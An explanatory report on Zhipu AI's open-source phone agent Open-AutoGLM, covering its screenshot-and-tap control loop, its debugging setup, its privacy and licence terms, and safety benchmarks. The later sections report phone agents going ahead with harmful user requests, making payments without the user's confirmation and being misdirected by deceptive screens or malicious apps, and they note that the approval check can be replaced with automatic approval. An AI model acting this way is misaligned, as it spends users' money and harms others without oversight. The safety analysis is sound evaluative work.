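# Open-AutoGLM: Zhipu AI's Open Phone Agent and Its Cautions on Use

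## What Zhipu released and how the agent operates a phone

Open-AutoGLM is a free phone agent, a software package that lets an AI model operate a smartphone. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which goes by Z.ai abroad, published it in December 2025. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as a coffee order or a hotel search, and the agent carries it out in the phone's own apps by reading the screen and then tapping, swiping and typing. Its two main parts are a control program that runs on a computer connected to the phone and AutoGLM-Phone-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that takes screenshots as input and chooses the next action.

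The release lets anyone with a suitable computer run software that sends real messages and places real orders through the messaging, shopping and payment apps on their own phone. The software can also operate another person's phone once somebody has switched on that phone's debugging mode and approved the connection. The companies behind the apps don't have to agree, because the agent uses the same screen a person would.

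Zhipu also runs a consumer product under the AutoGLM name, here called hosted AutoGLM. Since 2025, it has carried out tasks on virtual phones in Zhipu's cloud. Hosted AutoGLM and the open package share a history and many developers, but they are different systems, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### From invited testers to a public download

Zhipu grew out of a research group in Tsinghua University's computer science department and is now a listed company, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Zhipu says it began work on AutoGLM in April 2023. The earliest versions could do little more than tap and swipe. They sometimes finished a short task, but more often got lost or stuck in a loop. The team spent nearly a year going through the failures, many of which came from ordinary problems such as pop-ups, slow networks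 and advertisements covering the page.

Zhipu released the first public version in October 2024 with a technical report, *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which described one agent for web browsers and another for Android phones. Anyone could install the browser plug-in, but Zhipu gave the Android app only to invited testers who had applied through a form. The app read and operated other apps through Android's accessibility service, an interface meant for software that helps people with disabilities. In demonstrations on the report's project page, the agent orders a half-sugar Americano through the delivery app Meituan, writes a five-star restaurant review, and likes the latest WeChat post by the user's boss and adds an admiring comment. A month after the release, Zhipu had AutoGLM send a "red packet", a digital gift of cash, by working through the payment screens one at a time.

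AutoGLM 2.0 followed in August 2025. *China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* (Xu, 2025) gives the example of a user ordering 20 bubble teas by voice with a discount coupon. The agent picks the items, applies the coupon and stops at the payment page, where the user presses confirm. By then Zhipu had moved the agent onto cloud phones, partly to keep it away from users' own devices. The company had also turned to reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, and ran it in thousands of virtual environments at once.

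The open release reversed the move to the cloud, since Open-AutoGLM operates whatever phone the user plugs in. The project page of Liu and colleagues dates the release to 8 December 2025, and TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported it a day later. Sources differ on the dates of earlier versions. Zhipu dates the first AutoGLM to 25 October 2024, while the project page gives 28 October. The *AutoGLM* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, dates version 2.0 to 10 September 2025, three weeks after Xu reported its launch.

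### What the package contains

Zhipu published the weights of AutoGLM-Phone-9B, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It also published the control program, tools for connecting the program to Android, documentation, and demonstrations covering more than 50 widely used Chinese apps, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and Meituan, according to TechNode. The weights are under the MIT licence and the code is under the Apache-2.0 licence. Both let anyone copy, alter and redistribute the material, including for profit, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Zhipu's list of contents does not include training data, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot retrace how Zhipu made it.

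According to its official model card, *AutoGLM-Phone-9B*, the model is adapted from GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, one of Zhipu's general models for images and text.

Zhipu then added a second model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B-Multilingual, for apps in English and other languages. The project's English README, *Open-AutoGLM*, lists Android support for apps including Gmail, WhatsApp, Amazon, Temu, eBay and Booking.com, though under a line about "mainstream Chinese applications". It lists a further 60 or more apps for HarmonyOS, the operating system of the phone maker Huawei. According to the source-code walk-through *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* (2026), the code could also operate iPhones by January 2026. Zhipu's guide to the hosted version of the second model, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, advertises food orders, purchases, ticket and hotel bookings, rental searches, and likes and comments on other people's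 posts.

Public interest was large and came early. SourcePulse's *Open-AutoGLM*, a snapshot of the code repository from May 2026, counted 25,366 stars (bookmarks by users of GitHub, the site that hosts the code), only 364 of them from the previous 30 days. Development had slowed too. RepoPilot's *zai-org/Open-AutoGLM* (2026), a machine-made survey dated 18 June, found 13 active contributors but no change to the code for about two months. The latest changes were mostly edits to the README and to links for the project's chat groups. The survey also found no test suite, although the README includes instructions for running one. This finding is weak because another part of the survey page contradicts it. The slowdown is better supported, since both snapshots show it.

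### One screenshot, one action

The agent uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a screenshot and a request, the model can name the next step and give the position of the button to press. Older office automation relied on scripts that people wrote by hand, with text recognition to find the right field on the screen, and Liu and colleagues point out that such scripts do not carry over to new situations. A vision-language model handles a redesigned page or an unfamiliar app much better because it draws on general knowledge of what screens look like.

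The other piece is the Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, which programmers normally use to test apps. A computer sends commands to the phone over a cable or a network, and the phone carries them out. These commands can capture the screen and produce taps and swipes, and apps generally respond to the taps as they would to a finger. For typing, the user also installs a small helper app called ADB Keyboard. HarmonyOS phones have a similar debugging tool, and on iPhones the program uses Apple's framework for testing apps.

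The model runs on a server, called the model service, and not on the phone. The server can be the user's own machine or a company's. Running the model on one's own machine requires downloading about 20 gigabytes of files, and the *Open-AutoGLM* README recommends a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Users can instead rent access from Z.ai, Novita AI, or Parasail. In either case, a screenshot leaves the phone at every step.

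*Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* traces what happens in the code after the user enters a request:

1. The control program captures the screen and looks up the name of the open app.
2. It sends both to the model service. On the first pass it adds the user's request and a set of standing instructions, which include the date and the required form of the answer.
3. The model produces a short piece of written reasoning about the screen, followed by a single line of code for one action.
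4. The program reads that line and carries out the action on the phone.
5. It deletes the old screenshot from the running record, keeps the text of the answer and the result, and starts again with a fresh screenshot.

Because earlier screenshots are deleted, the model sees only the current screen and must rely on its own notes for anything shown earlier. A price or an address that appeared three screens ago is lost unless the model wrote it down.

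The README lists ten actions. Launch opens an app, and Tap, Double Tap, Long Press and Swipe are touch gestures. Type enters text, Back and Home leave the current page, and Wait gives a slow page time to load. Take_over hands the phone to the user for a login or a verification code, which the project calls manual takeover. The program can also stop and ask the user to approve an action that the model marks as sensitive. A separate command, finish, ends the run.

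A run also ends after 100 steps, unless the user changes that limit. It ends early if the model service fails or if the model's answer is not in the required format, and the program counts a malformed answer as a completed task. Even in a normal run, the program relies on the model to report that the task is complete. The loop does not independently check that the message went to the right person or that the basket holds the right item.

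### A search for earphones

The README's standard example is a request to open eBay and search for wireless earphones. The phone starts on its home screen. The model's reasoning notes that eBay has to be open first, and its action is Launch, with "eBay" as the app. The program opens the app and takes a new screenshot. Now the reasoning notes that the search box needs a tap, and the program, having parsed the model's line of code, prints this:

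`{"_metadata": "do", "action": "Tap", "element": [499, 182]}`

The word "do" marks an action to perform, as opposed to the end of the task. The two numbers give the place to tap, measured across and then down from the top left corner. They are relative positions, which the program converts into pixels using the screen's width and height. They appear to be thousandths, since 499 would then be almost exactly halfway across and 182 a little under a fifth of the way down, about where a shopping app puts its search box. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the tap would land about 539 pixels from the left edge and 437 from the top. Because the numbers are relative, the same answer works on phones of different sizes if the app lays out its page the same way.

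The README's log then omits the steps before the program's final success message. The agent would still have to type the search terms and submit them, with a new screenshot and model response for each step.

A misplaced tap can't do serious harm in this example, but the agent taps "Pay" and "Send" buttons the same way. The phone receives only a pair of coordinates, without the button's label. The program doesn't take another screenshot between receiving the model's answer and tapping, so if an advertisement appears or the list moves while the model is working, the tap lands on whatever is now at that spot.

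Liu and colleagues at Zhipu wrote in 2024 that models were better at planning than at finding the right element on the screen, and that most errors came from picking the wrong one. They proposed having a planner describe the target in words, for instance as the submit button at the bottom right, and a separate component look up its coordinates. AutoGLM-Phone-9B instead puts the plan and the coordinates into a single answer. This makes the package simpler to run, but it leaves no written description of the intended button, separate from the model's free-form reasoning, that a program could compare with the tap.

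### Why Zhipu opened the code

Zhipu gave three reasons for the release. In one, it argued that if only a few manufacturers can build agents that use phones, other developers depend on what those manufacturers permit, and the device people use most becomes a gateway that somebody else controls. Large companies have entered this market. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched a consumer phone assistant in September 2026, with phone control still in beta. Zhipu also has a commercial interest. It sells models rather than phones, and Xu reported in August 2025 that it was already offering AutoGLM's abilities to makers of phones, watches, glasses and home appliances.

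Privacy was another reason. A phone agent encounters private chats, payments, photo albums and companies' internal systems, and Zhipu wrote that it neither wanted such data nor should have it. People who run the package on their own machines keep the data themselves, which is an advantage over a product that works only in the maker's cloud. Not everyone who installs Open-AutoGLM gets this advantage. The *Open-AutoGLM* README recommends using an already running model service, strongly so for beginners, and a beginner who rents that service from Z.ai sends Z.ai the screenshots.

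Zhipu invited phone makers, researchers and hobbyists to take the package apart and rewrite it, and said the result would then belong to them as well. The *AutoGLM-Phone-9B* download page has shown 19,466 downloads in one month, and it lists eight compressed versions of the model, which need less memory. Zhipu cannot recall any of these copies, and the licence lets developers change the control program, including by removing the part that asks the user for approval.

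## What the project's documents require, allow and warn against

Zhipu's main instructions for Open-AutoGLM are in the README, the guide at the front of the code repository. The model's download page and Z.ai's guide to the hosted model cover some of the same material. These documents explain in detail how to set up the agent but include much less about the risks.

### Opening the phone to a computer

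An Android phone does not accept a computer's debugging commands until its owner turns on a hidden menu called developer mode. The *Open-AutoGLM* README tells users to find the build number in the phone's settings and tap it about ten times. Developer mode exposes little by itself, but it reveals the switch for USB debugging, which opens the phone to the Android Debug Bridge. The owner must then allow that particular computer through a pop-up on the phone.

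Tapping "Allow" lets the computer do more than tap the screen. *AutoGLMPhone07-源码-ADB手势*, a Chinese programmer's annotated copy of the control code, shows the program using the same connection to check which app is open, start apps, capture the screen and copy files off the phone. Open-AutoGLM copies only its own screenshots, but other software on the computer can also use the connection, for instance to install apps or read photos in shared storage. The code saves each screenshot on the phone before copying it to the computer, then deletes only the computer's copy, so the last screenshot stays in the phone's storage until the next one overwrites it.

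Some phones also need "USB Debugging (Security Settings)" turned on. Without it, the agent can open apps but can't tap anything in them. The makers of those phones evidently consider simulated touch risky enough to require a separate setting. The *Open-AutoGLM* README lists the option under troubleshooting as a fix for taps that don't work, but doesn't explain why a phone maker would keep it separate from ordinary debugging.

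Open-AutoGLM enters text through ADB Keyboard, an app from an outside developer's GitHub page that the phone's owner has to enable as an input method. The program switches to this keyboard whenever it needs to type. An active Android keyboard receives everything its user types, including passwords, so the owner has to trust that developer as well.

The README also explains how to send commands over Wi-Fi instead of a cable, using port 5555, a numbered channel where the phone listens for connections. Any device on the same network can try that port, although the phone's owner should still have to approve an unfamiliar computer. The risk is modest at home, but strangers may be able to reach the port in a hotel or shared office. The README suggests checking whether a firewall is blocking the port if the connection fails. It doesn't advise which networks to avoid, and its setup instructions don't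 include switching debugging off afterwards.

Users can also have an AI coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code do the whole installation, and the README includes a ready-made request for this. Its checklist requires the assistant to confirm that the user has turned on the right settings, but not to explain what they expose. *Open-AutoGLM Quick Start for Coding Agent*, a separate guide for such assistants, puts the notice limiting the project to research in its last line.

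The README then suggests testing the installation by having the agent open Gmail and send an email to "File Transfer Assistant". In WeChat, that is a built-in contact people use to send files to themselves, so a test message reaches nobody else. Gmail has no such contact. Zhipu seems to have turned a harmless WeChat test into one where the agent searches a real address book for a name that probably isn't in it, and then sends an email.

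### Where the screenshots go

The screenshots sent to the model service include any message preview or verification code that drops down while the agent is working. By default, the program is set to use a model service on the user's own computer. If the model does run there, the screenshots go only from the phone to the computer, and Zhipu's promise that data stays with the user holds. Liu and colleagues advertise this arrangement on their project page with the words "Deploy locally with full control".

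Running the model yourself takes an expensive computer, and even the 24 gigabytes of graphics memory that the README recommends may be tight. The blogger 慕雪, in the setup tutorial *【AI】智谱AutoGLM部署教程*, cites a reply from the project's developers that 24 gigabytes is barely enough, and puts actual use at about 27 gigabytes, including memory shared with the rest of the computer. 慕雪 suggests renting a larger machine from AutoDL, a Chinese cloud service, and assures readers that they needn't worry about privacy because the data stays local when they deploy the model themselves. That is wrong for this setup, which sends every screenshot to a rented server. The user controls the software on that server, which helps, but another company owns the machine.

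Running one's own server also takes more care than the *Open-AutoGLM* README suggests. Its sample address begins with "http", so the connection is unencrypted. This is fine when everything runs on one computer, but the README tells people with a remote server to put in that server's address. Anyone who follows this literally sends screenshots across the internet unencrypted. The sample start command also lets the server load images from any folder on its machine, and the README asks users to follow the startup settings strictly. Users who know about these problems can fix them by encrypting the connection and restricting the server to a narrower folder.

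When a user runs the model through a hosted service, the company's terms govern what it may do with the data it receives. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to use what individual users submit to improve its services. The company promises not to do this with what "enterprises or developers" submit through its API, the interface through which programs call the model, unless they explicitly agree. Open-AutoGLM connects through the API, so the stricter rule should apply, but a private person who buys an API key to run the agent at home fits both descriptions. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers only individual users and refers API customers to a separate data-processing document. Novita AI and Parasail, the other hosts that Zhipu suggests, are separate companies, so Z.ai's commitments don't bind them.

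The *Terms of Use* also forbid users to give Z.ai other people's personal information without authorisation, which users are responsible for obtaining. A phone agent routinely sends such information. If a user asks it to answer a WeChat message, the screenshot contains the friend's name and words, and probably other people's too. Few people are likely to ask their friends before letting an agent read a chat, and the README doesn't suggest that they should.

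Z.ai's own guide, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, tells readers to enter their Z.ai key, but its sample command connects to ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models. A reader who copies the command sends both the key and a screenshot to the wrong company. This is probably a mistake, and the guide has no privacy warning that might lead a reader to notice it.

### Research only, under licences that allow any use

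The README and the *AutoGLM-Phone-9B* model card carry nearly the same notice. Zhipu restricts the project to research and learning, and forbids illegal access to data, interference with systems and any other unlawful activity. Both documents also link to the project's Terms of Use, which are separate from Z.ai's Terms of Use for its hosted services.

Neither licence limits use to research, and both permit commercial products. Zhipu encouraged such products by offering the code as ready-made infrastructure. TechNode's *Zhipu AI open-sources AutoGLM* (2025) reported that the company was addressing hardware makers and smartphone vendors as well as developers. The *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual* guide omits the research notice and lists "Commercial Validation" among the model's strengths.

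The licences allow a shop owner to use the agent to answer customers, and Zhipu has named customer service among the jobs it wants AutoGLM to do, but the notice rules this out. To enforce the notice, Zhipu would have to argue that a sentence in a README narrows a licence that grants broader rights. That case looks hard to win, especially against someone who got the code from a third party and never saw the README. The notice probably does more to warn users and distance Zhipu from misuse than to restrict them legally. As for the ban on unlawful activity, the law already applies to anyone who runs the software, whatever the licence.

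Z.ai has more power over its own customers because it can suspend their accounts. Its terms are also more specific than the README. They make a customer who builds a service for others fully responsible for it, and they forbid using bots to access data on other companies' services without authorisation. But they don't apply to anyone who runs the downloaded model on their own computer.

The advertising and the rules diverge on likes and comments. Z.ai's guide offers them as a use of the model. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, the agent likes three posts by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on X. Zhipu has also described an assistant that handles likes and comments in batches on a cloud phone. Yet the *Terms of Use* forbid customers from manipulating likes, views and shares or passing off AI-generated content as human, and they require a prominent label on AI output.

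Nobody would call it manipulation when a user has the agent like one post, but the same model and commands could be used for manipulation by having a hundred accounts like it. Comments raise a problem even at small scale, because the agent posts them under the user's name and the app doesn't show readers that a model wrote them. A restaurant review written by the hosted model appears to break Z.ai's terms unless the user adds a label.

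### Who decides that a payment needs approval

Suppose a user tells the agent to order lunch through a delivery app. When the agent reaches the button that places the order, the control program can't recognise it, because the model's output identifies the button only by coordinates. The model therefore has to determine whether the tap is sensitive. The order goes through unless the model marks the tap as sensitive, in which case the program prompts the user for approval. The README describes no spending limit or list of risky buttons that would catch an unmarked tap.

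The README includes a sample approval function, which prints a message on the computer and waits for the user to type "y". Any other answer counts as a refusal. This is a sensible default, but the user has to be at the computer. The function also receives only a line of text, which may not include the price or the shop's name, so a careful user would check the phone before answering.

Developers can replace this function with their own. The sample needs someone at a keyboard, so it would fail on a server that runs tasks unattended. A replacement might improve the check by showing the price on the phone and demanding a PIN, or it might approve everything, which takes one line of code. The README presents replacement as an ordinary feature and gives no warning about automatic approval.

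A different safeguard applies if the app opens a payment page after the order is placed. Android lets apps block screenshots of chosen pages, and banking and payment apps often do. When the phone reports that a screenshot has failed, the control program always substitutes a plain black image and labels it sensitive. According to the README, the agent will detect the black screen and ask the user to take over.

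The label does not appear to play any part in this. In the main loop, as *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* reproduces it, the program sends the model the picture and the app's name, but not the label. The part that carries out actions receives only the model's answer and the screen's dimensions. The model must therefore infer from the black picture that it has reached a protected page, but a timeout or a missing file produces the same picture. The app's name may not help, since the program recognises only the apps on its own list and reports any other as "System Home". If a banking app that isn't on the list were open, the model would receive a black picture with the name for the home screen.

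If the model outputs a request for manual takeover, the README's sample function prints the request and waits. The user enters the password or code on the phone, then presses Enter on the computer. The function doesn't check whether the payment succeeded, but the next screenshot may show whether it did.

The black screen is still the stronger protection, because it comes from the app and works even when the model misjudges the situation. The agent can't read a balance on a black screen, and it would have to tap without seeing the buttons. But it can still capture many screens where a tap has serious consequences. A shopping app with a saved card may complete a purchase without showing a protected page, and the "Send" button in a chat is normally visible. In those cases the user depends on the model to mark the tap.

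Developers have only weak ways to keep the agent out of an app altogether. The *Open-AutoGLM* README suggests naming the app in the model's standing instructions, but the model may not follow them. The program's Launch command won't open apps that aren't on its list, but the model can still open one by tapping its icon.

### From cloud phones to real ones

Zhipu moved its hosted version of AutoGLM to cloud phones in 2025 because it did not want the agent acting recklessly on a user's real phone or in their personal WeChat account. On a cloud phone, Zhipu said, people could replay and audit every action and step in when necessary, while sensitive data stayed separate. The company wanted to be sure the agent couldn't reach places it shouldn't before it learned to use a phone. About four months after launching the cloud version, Zhipu published software that runs on real phones, with whatever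 accounts their owners have logged into.

The open package keeps some of these protections. The owner can watch the phone and stop the program, and the README mentions a mode for going through a task one step at a time. By default the program prints the model's reasoning and each action, so a user who saves this output has a written log. But the log has no screenshots, because the program drops each one from its record after use. Someone trying to find out why the agent messaged the wrong person could not check the model's description of the screen. Users also lose the separation from personal data unless they recreate it.

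Zhipu's main argument for the release is about who holds the data. A cloud phone keeps the agent off the user's own device, but it puts the user's chats, orders and accounts on a computer that Zhipu runs. With the open package, a business can keep the data and logs on its own systems, decide what the agent may access, and meet its own legal obligations. Zhipu also admitted that AutoGLM had not encountered every phone and app, and it wanted other people to develop it further. These are good reasons to publish the code, but they don't make the agent less likely to act recklessly on a real phone, which was Zhipu's stated worry. The privacy policy and user agreement, both dated July 2025 in the MIT AI Agent Index, cover the hosted product and not the open package.

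Users can get much of both benefits by running the agent with test accounts on an emulator (a simulated phone on a computer) or a spare phone, and running the model on their own hardware. Z.ai's guide and the guide for coding assistants both list an emulator as a suitable device, but neither recommends one as a precaution. The README's sample tasks include opening TikTok and sending email.

The README, the model card and Z.ai's guide also give no figures for how often the agent taps the wrong thing, and no advice to log out of bank accounts or remove saved cards before using it. They don't mention deliberate deception either, although the agent reads whatever is on the screen and a stranger could write a message or web page meant to redirect it.

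## How the model performed in tests of skill and safety

Zhipu published success rates for other phone-agent models before it released Open-AutoGLM. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the first AutoGLM on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in nine apps on a simulated Android phone. AutoGLM completed 36.2% of the tasks, compared with 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 29.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

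Zhipu also tested AutoGLM on physical phones in seven Chinese apps, including WeChat, Taobao and the ticketing app 12306. People judged each run from start to finish, and AutoGLM completed 89.7% of the everyday tasks, such as calling a taxi or checking on the delivery of a shirt. Zhipu chose both the apps and the tasks, so the figure is a guide only to familiar errands. Later tests have been harder. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), the best general-purpose models completed about 60% of tasks across nine Chinese apps, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranged from 81% in WeChat to 24% in RedNote (Xiaohongshu).

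In September 2025, *MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported results for a 9-billion-parameter model built from GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, the same base model Zhipu used for its released model. Before any phone training, it completed 7.7% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test with 116 tasks in 20 apps. It completed 48.1% after training on expert demonstrations, 66.2% after training to write out its reasoning, and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 53.6% on AndroidLab. The reinforcement learning used practice tasks from both tests' environments, so the model probably handled those apps better than it would handle an arbitrary app on someone's phone.

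That model, MobileRL-9B, is closely related to AutoGLM-Phone-9B. In an early version of their abstract, Xu and colleagues wrote that their training framework "is adopted in the AutoGLM products", and the *AutoGLM-Phone-9B* model card cites their paper. But the research group's code page, THUDM's *MobileRL*, lists the released multilingual model separately, with different settings, because it outputs a point to tap, while MobileRL-9B outputs a box around the button. MobileRL-9B also received a structured description of each screen, which Open-AutoGLM doesn't send. The 80.2% therefore isn't a score for the released model. In a small trial reported in *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), AutoGLM completed 6 of 20 AndroidWorld tasks.

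The MobileRL reward depended only on whether an attempt finished the task and how quickly. A failed attempt earned 0, and a successful one earned 1 minus a penalty for taking more steps than the shortest successful attempt at the same task. With the penalty at full strength, a ten-step success earned 0.8 if another attempt had needed only eight steps. A step spent asking the user for approval therefore lowers the reward. The released model can ask for approval, so Zhipu presumably added something to the training method.

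*PhoneCLI* (Jiang, Xu and Huang, 2026) lists a score of 47.7% for the released model on AndroidLab. This is the highest score among the specialised phone models it compares, some of which are eight times as large. General models have moved ahead, however, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 68.8%. None of these scores measures harm, because an agent that gets stuck on the first page and one that sends a message to the wrong person both fail the task.

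### Safe choices and failures to act

The most detailed safety results come from PhoneSafety, a test by researchers at Tencent's Hunyuan AI team and two universities. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that counting harmful outcomes can make an incapable agent look safe. Suppose a user asks an agent to download a song, and the app demands a paid subscription. An agent that stops and asks the user has acted safely, and one that taps "subscribe" has not. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant spends no money, but only because it failed to do anything useful, and a more capable version might well have paid.

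To build the test, people carried out tasks on real Android phones in more than 130 Chinese apps. The researchers selected 700 safety-critical moments from 4,512 recordings. Each moment is a screen where the agent's next action decides whether harm is done. The agent receives the user's request, its recent actions, the current screen and a rule about what it may do without asking again, then proposes one action. The scorer compares this action with a safe one and an unsafe one chosen in advance, and counts it separately if it matches neither.

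Tang and colleagues ran eight agents and could score 684 cases automatically. AutoGLM 9B, evidently Zhipu's released model, took the safe action in 130 cases, the unsafe action in 65 and neither in 489. Here it is beside three others, with all figures in per cent:

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Not unsafe (safe + neither) | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
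| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 20.2 |

Gemini made a safe choice more than three times as often as AutoGLM, though a test that counted only harmful actions would rate AutoGLM slightly higher. The last column excludes cases in which an agent did nothing relevant. Of AutoGLM's 195 relevant actions, 130 were safe, so a third were unsafe. That is much worse than Gemini or Claude but much better than GELab-Zero, a small specialised phone model that often acted, usually unsafely.

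There is reasonable evidence that "neither" mostly reflects a lack of ability. Across the eight agents, those that did better on ordinary phone steps were also more likely to do something relevant at a risky moment, with a correlation of 0.906. Without AutoGLM, which came last on both measures, the correlation is about 0.79. When the researchers took the screenshots away from five general models on a smaller set of 200 cases, the average share of "neither" rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The models therefore looked less dangerous when they couldn't see the screen, and AutoGLM's results with screenshots are close to their results without them.

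### When the model has to ask first

AutoGLM's results differ sharply between kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Cases | Safe | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action needs the user's confirmation | 216 | 80 (37.0%) | 0 | 136 (63.0%) |
| User makes a harmful request | 192 | 31 (16.1%) | 64 (33.3%) | 97 (50.5%) |
| Agent could do more than the user asked | 163 | 18 (11.0%) | 1 (0.6%) | 144 (88.3%) |
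| Screen is deceptive | 77 | 0 | 0 | 77 (100%) |
| App requests an unnecessary permission | 36 | 1 (2.8%) | 0 | 35 (97.2%) |

The confirmation cases matter most to an ordinary user, because Open-AutoGLM asks for approval only when the model marks an action as sensitive. AutoGLM was the only one of the eight agents that never took the unsafe action in these cases. Gemini went ahead without approval in 8.8% of them and GELab-Zero in 23.6%. AutoGLM also made the safe choice far more often than the other three specialised phone models, the best of which reached 14.8%. Whatever Zhipu did to make the model ask for approval seems to have had some effect.

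A user who relies on the model to ask needs it to do so every time, though, and in 136 of the 216 cases it took neither the safe action nor the unsafe one. PhoneSafety tests only one decision per case, so the 0% unsafe rate doesn't cover what happens next. Open-AutoGLM would normally let the model try again, and it might then ask the user, do something irrelevant or press "Pay". Even for single decisions, 216 cases without an unsafe action are statistically compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1.4%, or one in 70. The result is mildly encouraging about the model's tendency to ask, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unattended with a saved card.

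Harmful requests from users led to 64 of AutoGLM's 65 unsafe actions. When AutoGLM gave a relevant response to such a request, it carried on about twice as often as it stopped. Gemini stopped in 78.1% of these cases. Open-AutoGLM's step of asking the user to confirm an action would add little protection here, because the person confirming it is the person who requested it.

On the 77 deceptive screens, AutoGLM neither fell for the trap nor found the safe way out. Gemini found it on 64.9% of them. AutoGLM's result isn't evidence that it resists deception, because it took no relevant action on any of these screens. Researchers at Nanjing University reported in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that a malicious app could misdirect all six Android agents they tested, including AutoGLM.

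### How much of the failure belongs to the model

PhoneSafety tests a model's individual decisions on recorded screens, without Open-AutoGLM's control program or confirmation step, so it can't show whether a user would have caught a bad action at the approval prompt or whether the agent would have recovered from a useless one.

A more specific problem with the 71.5% is that the scorer may have been unable to read many of AutoGLM's answers. In harmful-request cases where the safe answer was to end the task, the scorer counted any other readable action as unsafe and used "neither" only for answers it couldn't read. AutoGLM got "neither" in 97 of the 192 harmful-request cases, compared with 27 for Gemini. If most of those 97 cases followed this rule, the scorer failed to read close to half of AutoGLM's answers to harmful requests. Open-AutoGLM's own program might have read them, since it is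 written for the model's format. Some of those answers could have been refusals and others harmful steps, so the model may be both more capable and more dangerous than its score suggests.

AutoGLM's taps also look odd. Tang and colleagues picked out 102 harder cases in which the safe and unsafe actions were both taps, on well-separated parts of the screen, and AutoGLM hit neither target in any of them. The scorer accepted any tap within 0.14 of a target, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1. The two target areas together cover up to 12% of the screen, so random tapping would hit one of them in perhaps ten cases. Poor aim alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The model may have been doing something other than tapping, or the scorer may have misread its answers or coordinates.

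The researchers did find one such fault in Claude, whose taps were consistently off target on the ordinary phone steps, so they allowed it a wider margin in that part of the study. They made no similar adjustment for AutoGLM. They also acknowledge that "neither" mixes several causes, including weak perception, unfamiliar apps and badly formatted output.

The wording of the instructions also matters. When the researchers gave Gemini a looser rule about when to ask, its share of "neither" rose from 30.0% to 46.5% on the smaller set of 200 cases. AutoGLM may be especially sensitive to wording because Zhipu built it to work with a particular set of standing instructions. THUDM warns people testing the multilingual model not to substitute the other version, since the two need different instructions.

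Tang and colleagues checked whether their scoring was too strict about requests for help. In some cases the safe answer was a particular tap, such as one refusing a permission, and an agent that asked the user instead was scored as "neither". AutoGLM did this 31 times. Counting all 31 as safe raises its safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5% and lowers its "neither" rate to 67.0%. This is one of the larger corrections among the eight agents, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

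In the same study, AutoGLM scored 26.7% on ordinary phone use, far below the 89.7% that Zhipu reported in 2024, but the two figures measure different things. The 26.7% is a score for individual actions, drawn from 7,168 steps in 304 recorded episodes, with no credit for recovering from a mistake later. The 89.7% is the share of whole tasks that an earlier agent completed on live phones, where it could make a mistake, go back and still succeed. If 26.7% were the real chance of getting each step right, and every step had to be right, an agent would complete a five-step task about once in 700 attempts and could not complete 47.7% of AndroidLab. Still, AutoGLM came last by more than 20 percentage points on ordinary steps in Chinese apps, the setting Zhipu built it for, and behind a model half its size, which is another reason to suspect a mismatch between the model and the test.

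Tencent has an interest in phone agents because it owns WeChat, one of the apps they operate. Nothing in the results suggests deliberate bias against AutoGLM, and the check on requests for help worked in its favour. Independent replication would still be valuable, and the researchers have published code and data that should make this easier. The obvious approach would be to run the same cases with Zhipu's own instructions and the code that Open-AutoGLM uses to read the model's answers.

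Feng and colleagues ran the unmodified AutoGLM-Phone-9B on 150 tasks designed to invite harm. Of all the steps, 3.58% were both harmful and carried out. The researchers report that 6.42% of the steps carried out were harmful, but their execution rate of 44.44% implies about 8%. These rates aren't comparable with PhoneSafety's 9.5%, because a whole task includes many harmless steps, such as opening an app or scrolling, whereas every PhoneSafety case is a risky moment.

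## How reviewers, the press and app companies judged it

The most systematic outside review of AutoGLM is in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT. It covers the hosted product, not the open package. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents from public material such as websites, papers, demos and governance documents. They did not test how any agent behaves.

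The AutoGLM entry reads "None found" in seven of the eight fields of its safety section. The reviewers found no published guardrails, sandboxing (confining an agent so that its mistakes can't spread), risk evaluation, safety results, outside testing or bug bounty. The seventh field covers known incidents, where finding none hardly counts against Zhipu. Gaps in safety information are common among the 30 agents reviewed, with nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* names only four agents whose developers published a system card (a report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent itself.

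The reviewers write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist. Zhipu may therefore have tested the hosted agent without publishing the results. The reviewers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so an uncorrected "None found" is weak evidence that the information doesn't exist.

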